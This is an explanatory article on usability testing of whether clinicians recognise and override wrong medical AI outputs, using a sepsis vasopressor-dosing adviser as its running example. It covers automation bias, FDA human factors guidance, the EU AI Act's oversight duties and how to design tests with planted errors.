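# Usability testing of whether clinicians can recognise and override a wrong AI system

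## What is being tested, and the terms needed to follow it

Many medical AI systems leave the final decision to a clinician. Their makers, and the hospitals that buy them, rely on that clinician to notice a wrong output and stop it before it harms the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Usability testing of clinician override checks whether clinicians notice and stop wrong outputs in practice. Clinicians use the system, usually on simulated patients, in cases where the study team knows the output is wrong, and the team observes what they do.

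Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. It can progress to septic shock, in which fluids given into a vein no longer keep up the blood pressure and the patient needs a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). Suppose an AI system recommends a steep increase in the vasopressor for an intensive care patient with sepsis who has infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure is already high. The extra drug would make the heart pump against even more resistance and would tend to push blood backwards through the leaking valves. Nothing in the software blocks the dose, so the doctor at the bedside is the only safeguard. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor,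 Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study with intensive care doctors, used a recommendation of this kind.

Habli and colleagues discuss software that could plausibly make such a mistake. The AI Clinician, a prototype from Imperial College London, computes doses of fluid and vasopressor for each four-hour window from 48 items in the patient's record. When they wrote, its developers had evaluated it only on past data. Its model takes no account of the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. It also can't use information missing from the record. Nobody can enter the fluid that a patient loses through skin and breath, for instance, so the software might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is waterlogged. The case for a human safeguard rests on doctors having information that the software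 lacks.

### Three steps, and how each can fail

An override is any act by which a clinician rejects, changes, stops or reverses what an AI system recommends or does. If a clinician accepts a dangerous dose that the system recommends, that is a missed override. Rejecting an acceptable output is a needless override. This also counts as a failure, because a clinician who rejected every recommendation would never miss an override but would get no benefit from the system.

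To protect the patient, the doctor has to recognise that the dose is wrong, intervene in time, and carry out the override so that the treatment changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, breaks down the use of any device in a similar way in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The user perceives information, interprets it, decides and acts, and the device then responds with feedback.

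Suppose first that the doctor has ten minutes and knows the infusion pump well. She reads the recommendation, reasons that septic patients often need more vasopressor, and approves it. She may not have looked at the monitor, or she may have taken its high reading for a measurement fault. Either way, she failed to recognise the error, so the time and the working controls didn't help her. The two failures call for different remedies, because a larger display might help a doctor who overlooked the reading but not one who misinterpreted it.

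Suppose the doctor sees at once that the dose is wrong and could cancel it in seconds, but first sees the recommendation after a nurse has programmed the pump. Vasopressors act within minutes, so the intervention window may have closed. This window runs from the moment when someone could first detect the error to the last moment at which an override still prevents harm. Hesitation can use up the same minutes, because a doctor who doubts the dose may still wonder whether the system has picked up something he has not. Festor and colleagues allowed for a gap between doubting a dose and stopping it by asking doctors how far they agreed with the recommendation and whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. A doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking that it endangers the patient, so disagreement alone is weak evidence that anyone would have stepped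 in.

The last step can fail even when the first two go well. A doctor may spot the error and promptly press "reject", but the button may only close the message and leave the pump at the new rate, or the doctor may misplace the decimal point when typing the old dose back in. A questionnaire would record a success while the patient kept receiving the wrong dose. FDA's guidance also covers failures at this stage, where physical actions may be "incorrect, inappropriately timed, or impossible to accomplish". A study that shows clinicians a recommendation and asks whether they accept it therefore tests little beyond recognition.

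### From advice to automatic action

How hard the steps are depends largely on what happens if the clinician does nothing. With a system that only gives advice, the treatment stays the same until somebody orders a change. To override the system, the doctor declines the recommendation and prescribes something else. The system also gives the doctor a definite proposal, which is at least an occasion to think. Habli and colleagues see a dilemma even here, because the advice adds little if doctors take the time to form their own opinion, and doctors are no safeguard if they accept it blindly.

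Other systems flag or sort cases, for example by moving suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. A clinician can reject a false flag, but when a flag is missing they have to find the problem unprompted and treat the case as urgent despite its place in the queue. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* reports a concern among interviewees that staff under pressure may come to read the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk, even where a human expert still reads every image. The delay itself can harm the patient, because it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone opens the scan.

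A closed-loop system, at the far end, measures the patient and adjusts treatment by itself while the clinician supervises. The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, discusses one in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), an autonomous infusion pump that calculates rates and alters them as the patient's condition changes. If such a pump were delivering the vasopressor and its pressure sensor hung too high beside the bed, the sensor would read falsely low, and the pump would raise the dose even if the true pressure was already high. The doctor would see no recommendation to weigh, and the wrong dose would run until somebody stopped it. Stopping it may not be enough, because a patient who depends on a vasopressor can deteriorate quickly without it, so someone has to set a safe rate by hand. CIEHF recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's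 1983 argument about industrial automation, that people who take over from a machine need skills they no longer practise because of the machine, and need them under time pressure.

Sepsis treatment could end up at either end of this range. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, covers automated control as well as prediction and dosing advice. One product can also occupy several points on the range. CIEHF gives the example of an ambulance call centre where software ranks the symptoms without help, suggests a priority that the call handler may reject, and then dispatches the ambulance itself. It therefore makes more sense to ask what each function does if nobody intervenes than to place the whole product at one point on the range.

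Some devices are designed with only a weak human safeguard. CIEHF describes a screening system for diabetic eye disease that lets a general practitioner act on positive findings without interpreting the retinal photographs. That doctor has little chance of recognising a wrong result, even if they could respond to one quickly.

### Automation bias, complacency and the errors they lead to

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight against other evidence. A doctor who sees that a high blood pressure reading contradicts an AI recommendation, but follows the recommendation anyway, shows this bias. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically one that has proved reliable, so that its failures go unnoticed. For example, a nurse whose closed-loop pump has run faultlessly for months may stop comparing its readings with the patient's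 condition, and so not notice when the sensor slips. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to situations in which several tasks compete for a person's attention.

Researchers classify the resulting errors by what the person did. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the system failed to flag. For example, a prescriber using software that checks electronic prescriptions might change a sound prescription because of a false alert (commission) or overlook a dangerous one because no alert appeared (omission).

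Researchers disagree on how the two pairs of terms fit together. Mosier and colleagues put both kinds of error under automation bias, which they describe as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software). Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. The distinction is also unclear in clinical writing. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, say that clinicians with automation bias accept the system's guidance and stop searching for confirming evidence, which is close to failing to monitor.

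It seems safest to separate the error from its cause. An observer can see that a doctor followed wrong advice, but has to infer why. A junior doctor might accept an excessive dose because she does not know the right one, and a radiologist might overlook an unflagged tumour that he would also have missed without the software. One way to investigate the cause is to compare clinicians with and without the system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* did this by including a condition with no decision support.

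### What kind of test this is

In a usability test, people carry out realistic tasks with a product while a team observes where they go wrong. For a medical device, the participants should be representative users, meaning people whose profession, experience and training match those of the eventual users. A test of the sepsis adviser therefore needs intensive care doctors, not medical students or the company's engineers. Most of this testing is done in simulation, for example with a manikin in place of the patient. To test whether participants override a wrong output, the team prepares one in advance, called a planted error, and lets them come across it as they work.

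A formative test takes place during development, to find problems while the designers can still fix them. The product may be only a mock-up. The team can interrupt to discuss a difficulty, or ask participants to think aloud as they work. FDA accepts company employees as participants at this stage, but warns that their performance could be misleading. A formative test of the sepsis adviser might reveal that doctors approve the excessive dose because the current blood pressure is on a different screen. The designers would then move the blood pressure reading and test again.

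A human factors validation test, or summative test, comes at the end and is meant to show that the intended users can use the finished design safely. It has to include every critical task, which FDA defines as one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. FDA does not accept thinking aloud in this test, because people do not normally use devices that way. This matters for overrides because a doctor who has to explain each decision may well catch an error that she would otherwise have let pass. FDA's August 2026 revision of the guidance shortened the definition of formative evaluation, among other changes, but Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, considers the central framework intact.

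The AI model's accuracy is measured separately from usability, by comparing the model's outputs with a reference standard or with past cases, and this needs no clinician to use the system. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) did both kinds of work in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They evaluated a system's recommendations retrospectively in 6,928 patients, then ran an experiment in which 228 US critical care physicians made treatment decisions with its advice. The model's error rate and the rate at which clinicians miss its errors both affect safety. If a model is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and clinicians miss one wrong output in ten, they will miss about 2 wrong outputs in every 1,000 cases, provided that they miss errors as often in practice as in the test.

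Regulators also treat the two questions separately. At a July 2026 town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. A manufacturer that changes only the detection algorithm, and not the user interface, needs to send FDA only a short conclusion and summary on human factors. That is reasonable for the screens and buttons, but a new algorithm may make different mistakes from the old one, and clinicians who had learned to catch the old mistakes might not catch the new ones.

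A clinical trial measures what happens to patients. Investigators could not ethically plant a dangerous vasopressor dose in a real patient's treatment, so they can observe clinicians overriding a wrong recommendation only when the system happens to make one. A simulation can show every participant the same error, but it does not directly measure survival. FDA allows manufacturers to collect human factors data within a clinical study, and recommends testing under actual conditions of use where simulation cannot adequately reproduce how people work with the device.

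## How overriding the AI becomes a task that regulators expect to see tested

Under FDA's approach, what a manufacturer must test depends on what it expects the user to do. FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must also be capable of causing harm and must not be caused solely by device failure.

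Suppose the sepsis adviser recommends an unsafe vasopressor dose and the doctor approves it. The software has failed, but the doctor could have refused the dose, so the software isn't the only cause. Whether that approval differs from what the manufacturer expected depends on the manufacturer's case for safety. If that case relies on doctors refusing unsafe doses, then refusing them is a task and a missed override is a use error. FDA wrote its definition of use error for devices of every kind, so applying it to AI advice is an inference, but its guidance does recognise hazards that arise from device failure and use together. A manufacturer that did not want to rely on the doctor would have to control the unsafe dose another way, for example with a hard limit in the pump.

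### From a list of tasks to a test

The process comes from FDA's human factors guidance, revised on 3 August 2026. Research Collective lists new definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of a model report outline among the changes. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the new definitions bring FDA's terms closer to international standards, including IEC 62366-1 on usability, without changing the expectations for validation testing. The steps that FDA set out in 2016 therefore still apply.

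The manufacturer begins by listing every task. FDA's example is a blood glucose meter with seven tasks, which end with reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. Tasks therefore include judgements as well as physical actions. For the sepsis adviser, the list might include reading the recommended dose, comparing it with the patient's blood pressure, accepting or rejecting it, entering a different dose, and checking that the pump delivers the new dose.

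Next the manufacturer identifies the critical tasks by the severity of the possible harm, not its probability, because FDA considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine. A manufacturer therefore can't take "reject an unsafe dose" off the critical list by showing that its AI model rarely recommends one. Serious harm means death or serious injury. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft that FDA has since replaced, counted an injury as serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

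Analysts can use two methods to find possible errors in each task. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from the task and work out what could go wrong. In fault tree analysis, they start from the bad outcome, here a patient receiving a dangerous dose, and work back to its causes, which would include both the wrong output and the doctor's approval. Both methods depend on what the analysts can imagine, and FDA warns that use errors often surprise them, so it also wants to see people using the device.

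The use-related risk analysis brings all this together in a table with a row for each task. The example row below is laid out vertically. Its headings follow FDA's slides from the July 2026 town hall, but the entries are invented for the sepsis adviser.

| Column | Entry for the sepsis dosing adviser (illustration) |
|---|---|
| User task | Reject an unsafe vasopressor dose |
| Possible use error | Doctor approves the dose, or rejects it on screen but leaves the pump at the new rate |
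| Hazardous situation | Excess vasopressor running into a patient whose blood pressure is already high |
| Potential harm | Backward flow through leaking heart valves, heart failure, death |
| Severity | Highest level on the manufacturer's scale |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control measures | Software blocks any increase while blood pressure is above target; current pressure and dose appear beside the recommendation; instructions list what the model leaves out |
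| Validation method | Simulated case with a planted unsafe dose; separate questions on the model's limits |

The hazard, meaning the potential source of harm, is the excess drug. A careful analyst would split this row into several, because approving the dose and failing to reset the pump have different causes and need different controls. The table also needs a row for needless overrides. A patient in septic shock who doesn't get a vasopressor can die of low blood pressure, so "accept a dose that the patient needs" is probably a critical task too.

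The controls in the row differ in how much they depend on the doctor. The block on increases works even if nobody notices the error, whereas the instructions help only a doctor who has read and remembered them. If participants make errors on critical tasks in the validation test, FDA does not accept more training or better instructions as a fix unless the manufacturer supplies data showing that the change works.

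The last step is the human factors validation test, which uses representative users, realistic conditions and, by custom, at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. FDA wants the manufacturer to observe critical tasks wherever possible and to use questions only for knowledge that can't be observed in behaviour. Observation matters here because a doctor may answer correctly that the model ignores heart valve disease and still approve the dose at the bedside.

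### What the manufacturer has to send to FDA

How much of this work FDA sees before it authorises a device depends on its guidance on submission content, which it published in May 2026 and has applied since 1 August. According to the Federal Register notice, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), the guidance binds neither FDA nor the public, and manufacturers may take another approach that complies with the law.

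The guidance takes the manufacturer through up to four decision points. Point A is whether the submission modifies an existing device. If it does, point B is whether the modification changes the user interface, the intended users, uses or environments, the training or the labelling. If it changes none of these, the submission falls into Category 1 and needs only a conclusion and a short summary. If it changes any of them, or if the device is new, the manufacturer goes to point C. This is whether a new device has any critical tasks, or whether a modification adds or affects any. If not, the submission falls into Category 2, and the manufacturer explains why the submission includes no validation test.

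In the 2022 draft, a "yes" at point C led to Category 3, which requires a full report with validation results. The final version adds point D, where the manufacturer weighs the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls. The manufacturer can now argue for Category 2 even if critical tasks exist. FDA's example of a Category 2 device is a simple blood lancet with a retracting blade, much like others on the market. An implantable pump whose programming screen changes from monochrome to a colour touchscreen goes into Category 3.

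The sepsis adviser would probably belong in Category 3. It is new, it has critical tasks, and a system for dosing critically ill patients has no long record of safe use. But point D leaves room for argument. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical*, describes complex interfaces as ones that involve programming, monitoring or many steps, and expects FDA and industry to disagree over some cases. A screen with one recommended dose and two buttons looks simple by that description, so a manufacturer that looked only at the screen could underrate the difficulty of judging the dose. At the town hall, FDA staff declined to define complexity, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what it means.

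A device's category affects the paperwork but not the standard of testing. FDA's presenter agreed that a Category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device, and added that the category does not determine "what human factors processes should be applied". Manufacturers must still follow their own procedures for deciding when to test, and FDA recommends that they keep the records. Lenz thinks inspectors may now look at those records more closely, and advises companies to have their results ready because FDA's reviewers usually expect to see them.

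### When the algorithm changes and the screen does not

This arrangement is harder to maintain in the lesion-detection example from the town hall. FDA's *Product Classification* describes such a system as working with an endoscope to draw the doctor's attention to images that may show an abnormality. The doctor remains responsible for everything else in view. In a copy published by Innolitics, FDA's review of one such product, GI Genius, includes the condition that the device does not replace clinical decision making.

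Only the algorithm changes, so the submission stops at point B, in Category 1. In the sample wording on FDA's slides, the manufacturer states that the algorithm change does not affect the interface, labelling or training and that no further risk controls are necessary. Point B does not list changes in the kind of mistake the software makes.

Suppose the old version of the software often missed small polyps, while the new one finds most of those but misses more flat ones, and is more accurate overall. An endoscopist who had learned to search for small polyps when the software flagged nothing now needs to search for flat ones, even though the screen looks the same. This is an inference from how people learn a system's typical errors, not a finding about any product.

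The inference has some support in FDA documents. In its human factors guidance, FDA tells manufacturers who modify a device to analyse every aspect of users' interactions that the change affects, "either directly or indirectly". A new pattern of errors seems a fair example of an indirect effect. In its 2025 draft on AI devices, FDA also lists a model that changes through repeated updates among the conditions that make outputs harder to interpret.

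FDA's position is reasonable, though, because Category 1 limits only the human factors material. The manufacturer still has to support the new algorithm's performance, and if it does so with a study of doctors using the software, FDA will learn something about how they cope with the new errors. The example also covers fewer updates than it first seems to. If the labelling gives detection rates and those rates change, the answer at point B becomes "yes", and the manufacturer must then consider whether the change affects a critical task. A gap remains when an update shifts the errors without altering the labelling, because FDA then relies on the manufacturer to notice that the doctors' task has changed.

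### What the 2025 draft on AI devices adds

FDA published the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* for comment in January 2025 and marked it "not for implementation". Anyone preparing a submission should check for a final version before relying on the draft's wording.

Section X of the draft separates the model's accuracy from the device's usability, but it also draws on the idea of the human-AI team from an earlier set of machine learning principles. When a clinician makes the final decision, FDA may want to know how well the clinician performs with the device, as well as how accurate the model is alone. In medical imaging, the usual method is a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the software.

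Doctors using an AI can score well overall even if they rarely override its mistakes. Suppose doctors working alone read 80 of 100 scans correctly, and the AI reads 90 correctly. With the AI's help, the doctors get 87 of those 90 right, but only 1 of the 10 that the AI got wrong. Their total still rises from 80 to 88. To show how often doctors correct the AI, researchers have to report the cases with wrong outputs separately.

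Appendix D covers usability where a device has no critical task, or where the manufacturer needs evidence beyond the validation test. FDA is concerned that users may be unable to check an AI recommendation for themselves, because even full information about a deep neural network may not explain why it gave a particular answer. The problem grows when users have little training in interpreting models, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism, and when updates change the model. The sepsis adviser could meet all four conditions.

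FDA wants evidence that users can find important information, understand it and apply it in real clinical decisions. For complex devices, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. It also widens its concern from serious harm to any risk from misinterpretation. But FDA doesn't call for planted errors in either Section X or Appendix D, so a manufacturer could show that doctors understand correct outputs and learn little about how they respond to wrong ones.

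### Software that falls outside the process

This applies only to software that US law treats as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. In effect, Congress let the clinician's ability to check the software substitute for FDA review.

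FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support read that exemption narrowly, partly because of automation bias. FDA argued that people are more likely to rely too much on software when it gives a single answer or when they are under time pressure. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it added conditions Congress had not written. In its January 2026 revision, FDA eased its approach to software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

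The dispute is over whether being able to review a recommendation is enough for a product to be exempt. The statute's wording supports the industry's reading, because it concerns what a clinician can do. But a doctor who can open the reasoning behind a dose may still approve the dose without reading that reasoning, and a single recommendation gives the doctor no alternative to compare it with. If a product is exempt, its maker may never have to test for these problems. The sepsis adviser would probably not qualify for the exemption, because a doctor treating shock has little time to review anything.

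### The European Union writes the override into law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state is especially important for a closed-loop vasopressor pump, because simply switching it off is unsafe.

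The Act treats medical AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an independent body to assess it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so the sepsis adviser would almost certainly count as high-risk. That regulation already requires manufacturers to reduce the risks of use error and to consider users' knowledge, training and working environment. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, treats the two laws as complementary in its 2025 guidance, MDCG 2025-6. The AI Act also lets manufacturers combine the testing and documentation for both laws.

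IEC 62366-1 provides a method for this testing. The manufacturer identifies the ways of using the device that could lead to harm, improves the interface, and then evaluates the finished design with users. Because the standard covers medical devices in general, the manufacturer has to decide for itself whether to include cases in which the AI is wrong. Article 14 doesn't settle this either. It requires that people be able to override the system and stay aware of automation bias, but a provider might claim that a warning in the manual meets the second requirement. Testing is needed to find out whether the warning changes what doctors do.

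These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices.

### No text sets a pass mark

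Neither FDA nor the EU specifies what share of clinicians must catch a wrong output. FDA describes human factors validation as mainly qualitative, and says its purpose is not to measure how often an error occurs or to judge the device against "numerical acceptance criteria". The manufacturer must define success on each task in advance, but that definition covers one participant's performance, not the proportion who succeed. For the accuracy of AI models, however, FDA's 2025 draft calls for success criteria set in advance and for confidence intervals. The AI Act comes closest to a pass mark in Article 9, which requires testing against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds but lets the provider choose them. IEC 62366-1 sets out a process but no required success rate.

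If 3 of 15 doctors in a usability test approve an unsafe dose, no rule determines whether the device passes or fails. FDA expects the manufacturer to find out why the three approved it and to change the design if a change would help. If serious errors persist, the manufacturer has to show that it can't practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

This approach works well for a badly placed button, where a single participant's mistake can expose the flaw. But a doctor may fail to override the AI without any interface flaw, because they saw the dose and the blood pressure and still trusted the software. The manufacturer's case for safety then depends on how often doctors do this, which FDA's validation test is not designed to measure.

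## Designing the test: participants, setting and planted errors

The number of doctors who approve an unsafe dose in a test depends on both the product and how the study team sets up the test. Senior specialists with plenty of time will probably catch an absurd dose, while junior doctors using the same software will probably miss more errors when the dose is slightly excessive and appears halfway through a busy run of good ones. Readers therefore need to know what the team chose and whether each choice tends to raise or lower the number of missed overrides.

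### Participants and their training

The FDA treats users as separate groups if they do different tasks with the device or if their characteristics would probably affect how they use it. For the sepsis adviser, doctors who decide on the dose and nurses who program the pump are separate groups. Senior and junior doctors need separate groups only if experience changes how they respond to wrong advice, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) report that physicians at every level often fail to dismiss inaccurate computer advice, and that people with less expertise seem to follow it more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, also suggests that resident doctors and non-specialists may be more likely to accept advice uncritically. But in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, a study of hospital-admission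 prediction software with only 10 participants, the more experienced clinicians went along with the AI more often.

Testing only senior doctors may make the product look safer than it will be on a night shift staffed by trainees. The simplest protection is to recruit both groups and report their results separately. FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also lists the user's skill level among the subgroups to analyse where relevant.

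Many studies use convenience samples, recruiting whoever the researchers can easily reach. Festor and colleagues recruited partly this way and partly by advertising to a local hospital trust, and 21% of their doctors had some experience of AI research. Doctors who volunteer for an AI study may trust AI more than their colleagues do, or know more about how it fails. These differences would push the result in opposite directions, so the team should at least record participants' experience of AI and their attitude to it. FDA does not want the manufacturer's employees in a validation test, except in rare cases. It also expects participants to live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ elsewhere.

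Training can make a product look safer too. A doctor who has just heard that the model ignores heart valve disease will be looking out for patients who have it. FDA says participants should get the same training as real users, or none if real users would get none, and that some time should pass before the test because people forget. It accepts a gap of an hour in some cases and suggests a day or more in others. According to *Training Decay Selection for Usability Validation*, manufacturers typically shorten the gap because delays of days or weeks are hard to arrange. A warning about the model's limits may work well an hour after training but not a month later, so a short gap probably lowers the number of missed overrides in the test. The team should make the manual available if users would have it at work, but should not tell anyone to read it.

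### The setting

In the cheapest kind of test, clinicians read a written case with the AI's output and say what they would do. A team can give the same case to hundreds of people, but errors are easier to recognise because the text already contains the relevant facts and participants don't have to check a monitor or ask a nurse. However, some participants may take less care than they would at work because no patient is at risk. A written case also doesn't test whether they could change the settings on a pump.

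A test of overriding needs wrong outputs as well as realistic screens. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses by video and showed them a prototype that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. The researchers chose cases in which the prediction was right and only the quality of the explanation varied. This suited their aim of learning what clinicians thought of the explanations, but it gave participants no wrong alert to reject.

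If participants use working software at a desk, the team can see whether they overlook a number on a second screen or can't find the reject button. A simulation suite adds the patient, equipment and staff that would surround the software in practice. Festor and colleagues used a manikin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse. The same researcher played the nurse every time and gave only standard answers. The doctors had to gather the evidence against a bad recommendation themselves.

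The doctors in that study were under no time pressure. The FDA, however, wants a simulation to include whatever might affect use, such as dim lighting, several alarms, distractions and other tasks. A calm room probably makes it easier to override the AI, but researchers have not settled how much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous. It also notes that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, perhaps because some outputs are hard to check no matter how much time people have.

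Live clinical use has real workloads and consequences, but testers cannot plant dangerous errors in it. The FDA also cautions that staff in clinical studies are usually trained differently and supervised more closely than ordinary users. Closer supervision probably reduces missed overrides.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support. Under the guideline, authors should describe how they recruited users, what experience the users had and how the users learned to use the system. They should report how often users agreed with the system, when and why users departed from its recommendations, and whether its advice changed their minds. They should also explain how they defined and identified significant errors, including errors by users, and report how often these occurred, their apparent causes and their possible effects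 on patients. Because the guideline covers only reporting, a study can follow it fully without including any wrong outputs that clinicians needed to reject.

### Making the planted errors

The study team can plant errors the model has really made or invent new ones. Real errors show participants what they will face in practice, but they may occur in cases that are difficult for anyone. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, interviews with clinicians as they worked suggested that the cases the model got wrong were much harder to classify than those it got right. If doctors fail on such a case, the cause may be its difficulty rather than the AI's advice. The team can check this by giving the same case to similar doctors without the AI.

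Inventing an error lets the team control how dangerous it is and what evidence contradicts it, but the error may be too easy to spot. Festor and colleagues wrote all their recommendations themselves and defined the unsafe ones by extreme overdosing or underdosing. They acknowledge that this could have made doctors seem more likely to stop an unsafe dose than they are. A dose ten times too high tests whether doctors are paying attention, while one that would suit most patients but not this one tests whether they have compared the advice with the patient. A good test needs both kinds of error, and the team should report the results for each separately, because a combined figure would depend mainly on how many easy errors the team included.

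The team also has to be sure that the planted output is wrong. For a scan, a biopsy may confirm the error. For sepsis, nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, so the team has to rely on expert judgement. Festor and colleagues piloted their scenarios with specialists who did not take part in the experiment. A stricter method is to have several experts write down the range of doses they would accept before they see the AI's recommendation. In its draft on AI devices, FDA similarly asks manufacturers to describe how they hide the device's output from the people who set the reference standard, and that standard from the device's users. However, if the team drops every case on which the experts disagree, only the clearer errors remain, and participants will miss fewer of them.

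A planted error must look like any other output. If a wrong dose appears in a different font, or without the usual explanation, participants may notice that difference without recognising that the dose is dangerous. The easiest way to avoid this is to run the finished software and replace only the stored recommendation and any explanation that depends on it.

Errors of omission need a different design, because the participant sees nothing to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people make both omission and commission errors in aviation and monitoring tasks, so a test that contains only wrong advice would miss the omission errors. To plant an omission, the team removes the alert from a case that should trigger one, leaving enough evidence for the clinician to find the problem. The participant also needs another reason to be at the bedside, because a doctor whose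 only job is to look for missing alerts will search much harder than usual. Here too, the team needs a comparison group without the AI.

### Mixing errors with correct outputs

Most outputs should be acceptable. If every output were wrong, participants would soon learn to reject everything, and the team could not measure needless overrides. Some of the acceptable outputs should look unusual, to show whether participants are judging the advice or just rejecting whatever surprises them.

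The share of planted errors is a compromise between realism and time. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, a participant would see one error in every 50 cases on average, which would take almost six hours at seven minutes a case. In the study by Festor and colleagues, two in six recommendations were unsafe. Such a high share probably makes participants more vigilant than they would be at work, where long runs of good advice can make them complacent.

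The order of the cases also matters, because a doctor who sees a dangerous recommendation first may distrust the system for the rest of the session. Festor and colleagues therefore began every session with a safe recommendation and varied the order after that. A participant who has caught one planted error may still be suspicious of later recommendations. Each participant's response to the first error is closest to ordinary use, so the team should rotate the order of the cases and analyse those first responses separately.

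What participants hear about the system's reliability also affects how closely they check it. Festor and colleagues told their doctors that the system had performed well on past data but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively on new patients. This is more cautious than most product literature and may have encouraged checking. A validation test should give participants the information real buyers will receive. The team doesn't have to reveal the number of planted errors, but it shouldn't claim the system is always right, because participants would then be relying on a false statement from the researchers. The consent form can say that some equipment or information may be faulty and that a full explanation will follow.

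### Whose decision comes first

The team can ask for the doctor's own dose before showing the AI's, or show the AI's dose straight away. If the team asks first and the doctor then switches from a safe dose to the AI's dangerous one, the advice almost certainly caused the change. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a standard measure of automation bias that counts these switches from a correct judgement to a wrong one. If the team shows the AI's dose straight away, it needs a comparison group without the AI to tell whether a doctor who approves a bad dose would have chosen it anyway.

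However, asking doctors for their own answer first changes how they think. A doctor who has already assessed the patient can compare that assessment with the recommendation, and may also be reluctant to abandon an answer given in front of a researcher. Both effects probably reduce missed overrides, but the reluctance may also add needless ones. Other questions can act as prompts too. Festor and colleagues asked doctors after every recommendation whether they would stop the dose, which reminds them that it might need stopping.

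The validation test should show the case and the AI's advice in the same order as the product does in use. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that pathologists read the slide themselves before they see the AI's suggestions. If the product enforces this, the test should too. If the product shows its advice at once, asking for the doctor's decision first is still useful in a formative test, but in validation it would add a safeguard that real users don't have.

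### Finding out why an override failed

The team has to ask doctors why they let a dangerous dose run. FDA expects an interview about every use error, held after the participant has finished all the scenarios. The timing is especially important here, because asking about a bad dose mid-session would reveal that the team is planting errors. The questions should be neutral and start broadly. For example, the interviewer could ask "What did you make of the recommendation for the second patient?" rather than "Did you notice that the dose was dangerous?", which would encourage the participant to say yes.

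A clearer display or an automatic block on unsafe doses might help doctors who did not notice the problem. Doctors who noticed it but deferred to the system need something other than a clearer display, perhaps better information about what the model leaves out or a rule that they call a colleague when they have doubts. A doctor who rejected the dose but could not work the control needs a better control. FDA gives a hypothetical example of this kind, in which three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused them, and after a redesign nobody makes the error.

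Some failures fit none of these descriptions. A doctor may have examined all the evidence and still judged the wrong dose correct. The remedy might then be to limit the product to more experienced users, or to stop relying on the doctor to catch that error.

Interviews are limited evidence because people forget, and few doctors like to admit that they overlooked a high blood pressure reading. The FDA recognises that participants sometimes don't notice their errors or can't explain them. The team should therefore check each account against the video and the software's log.

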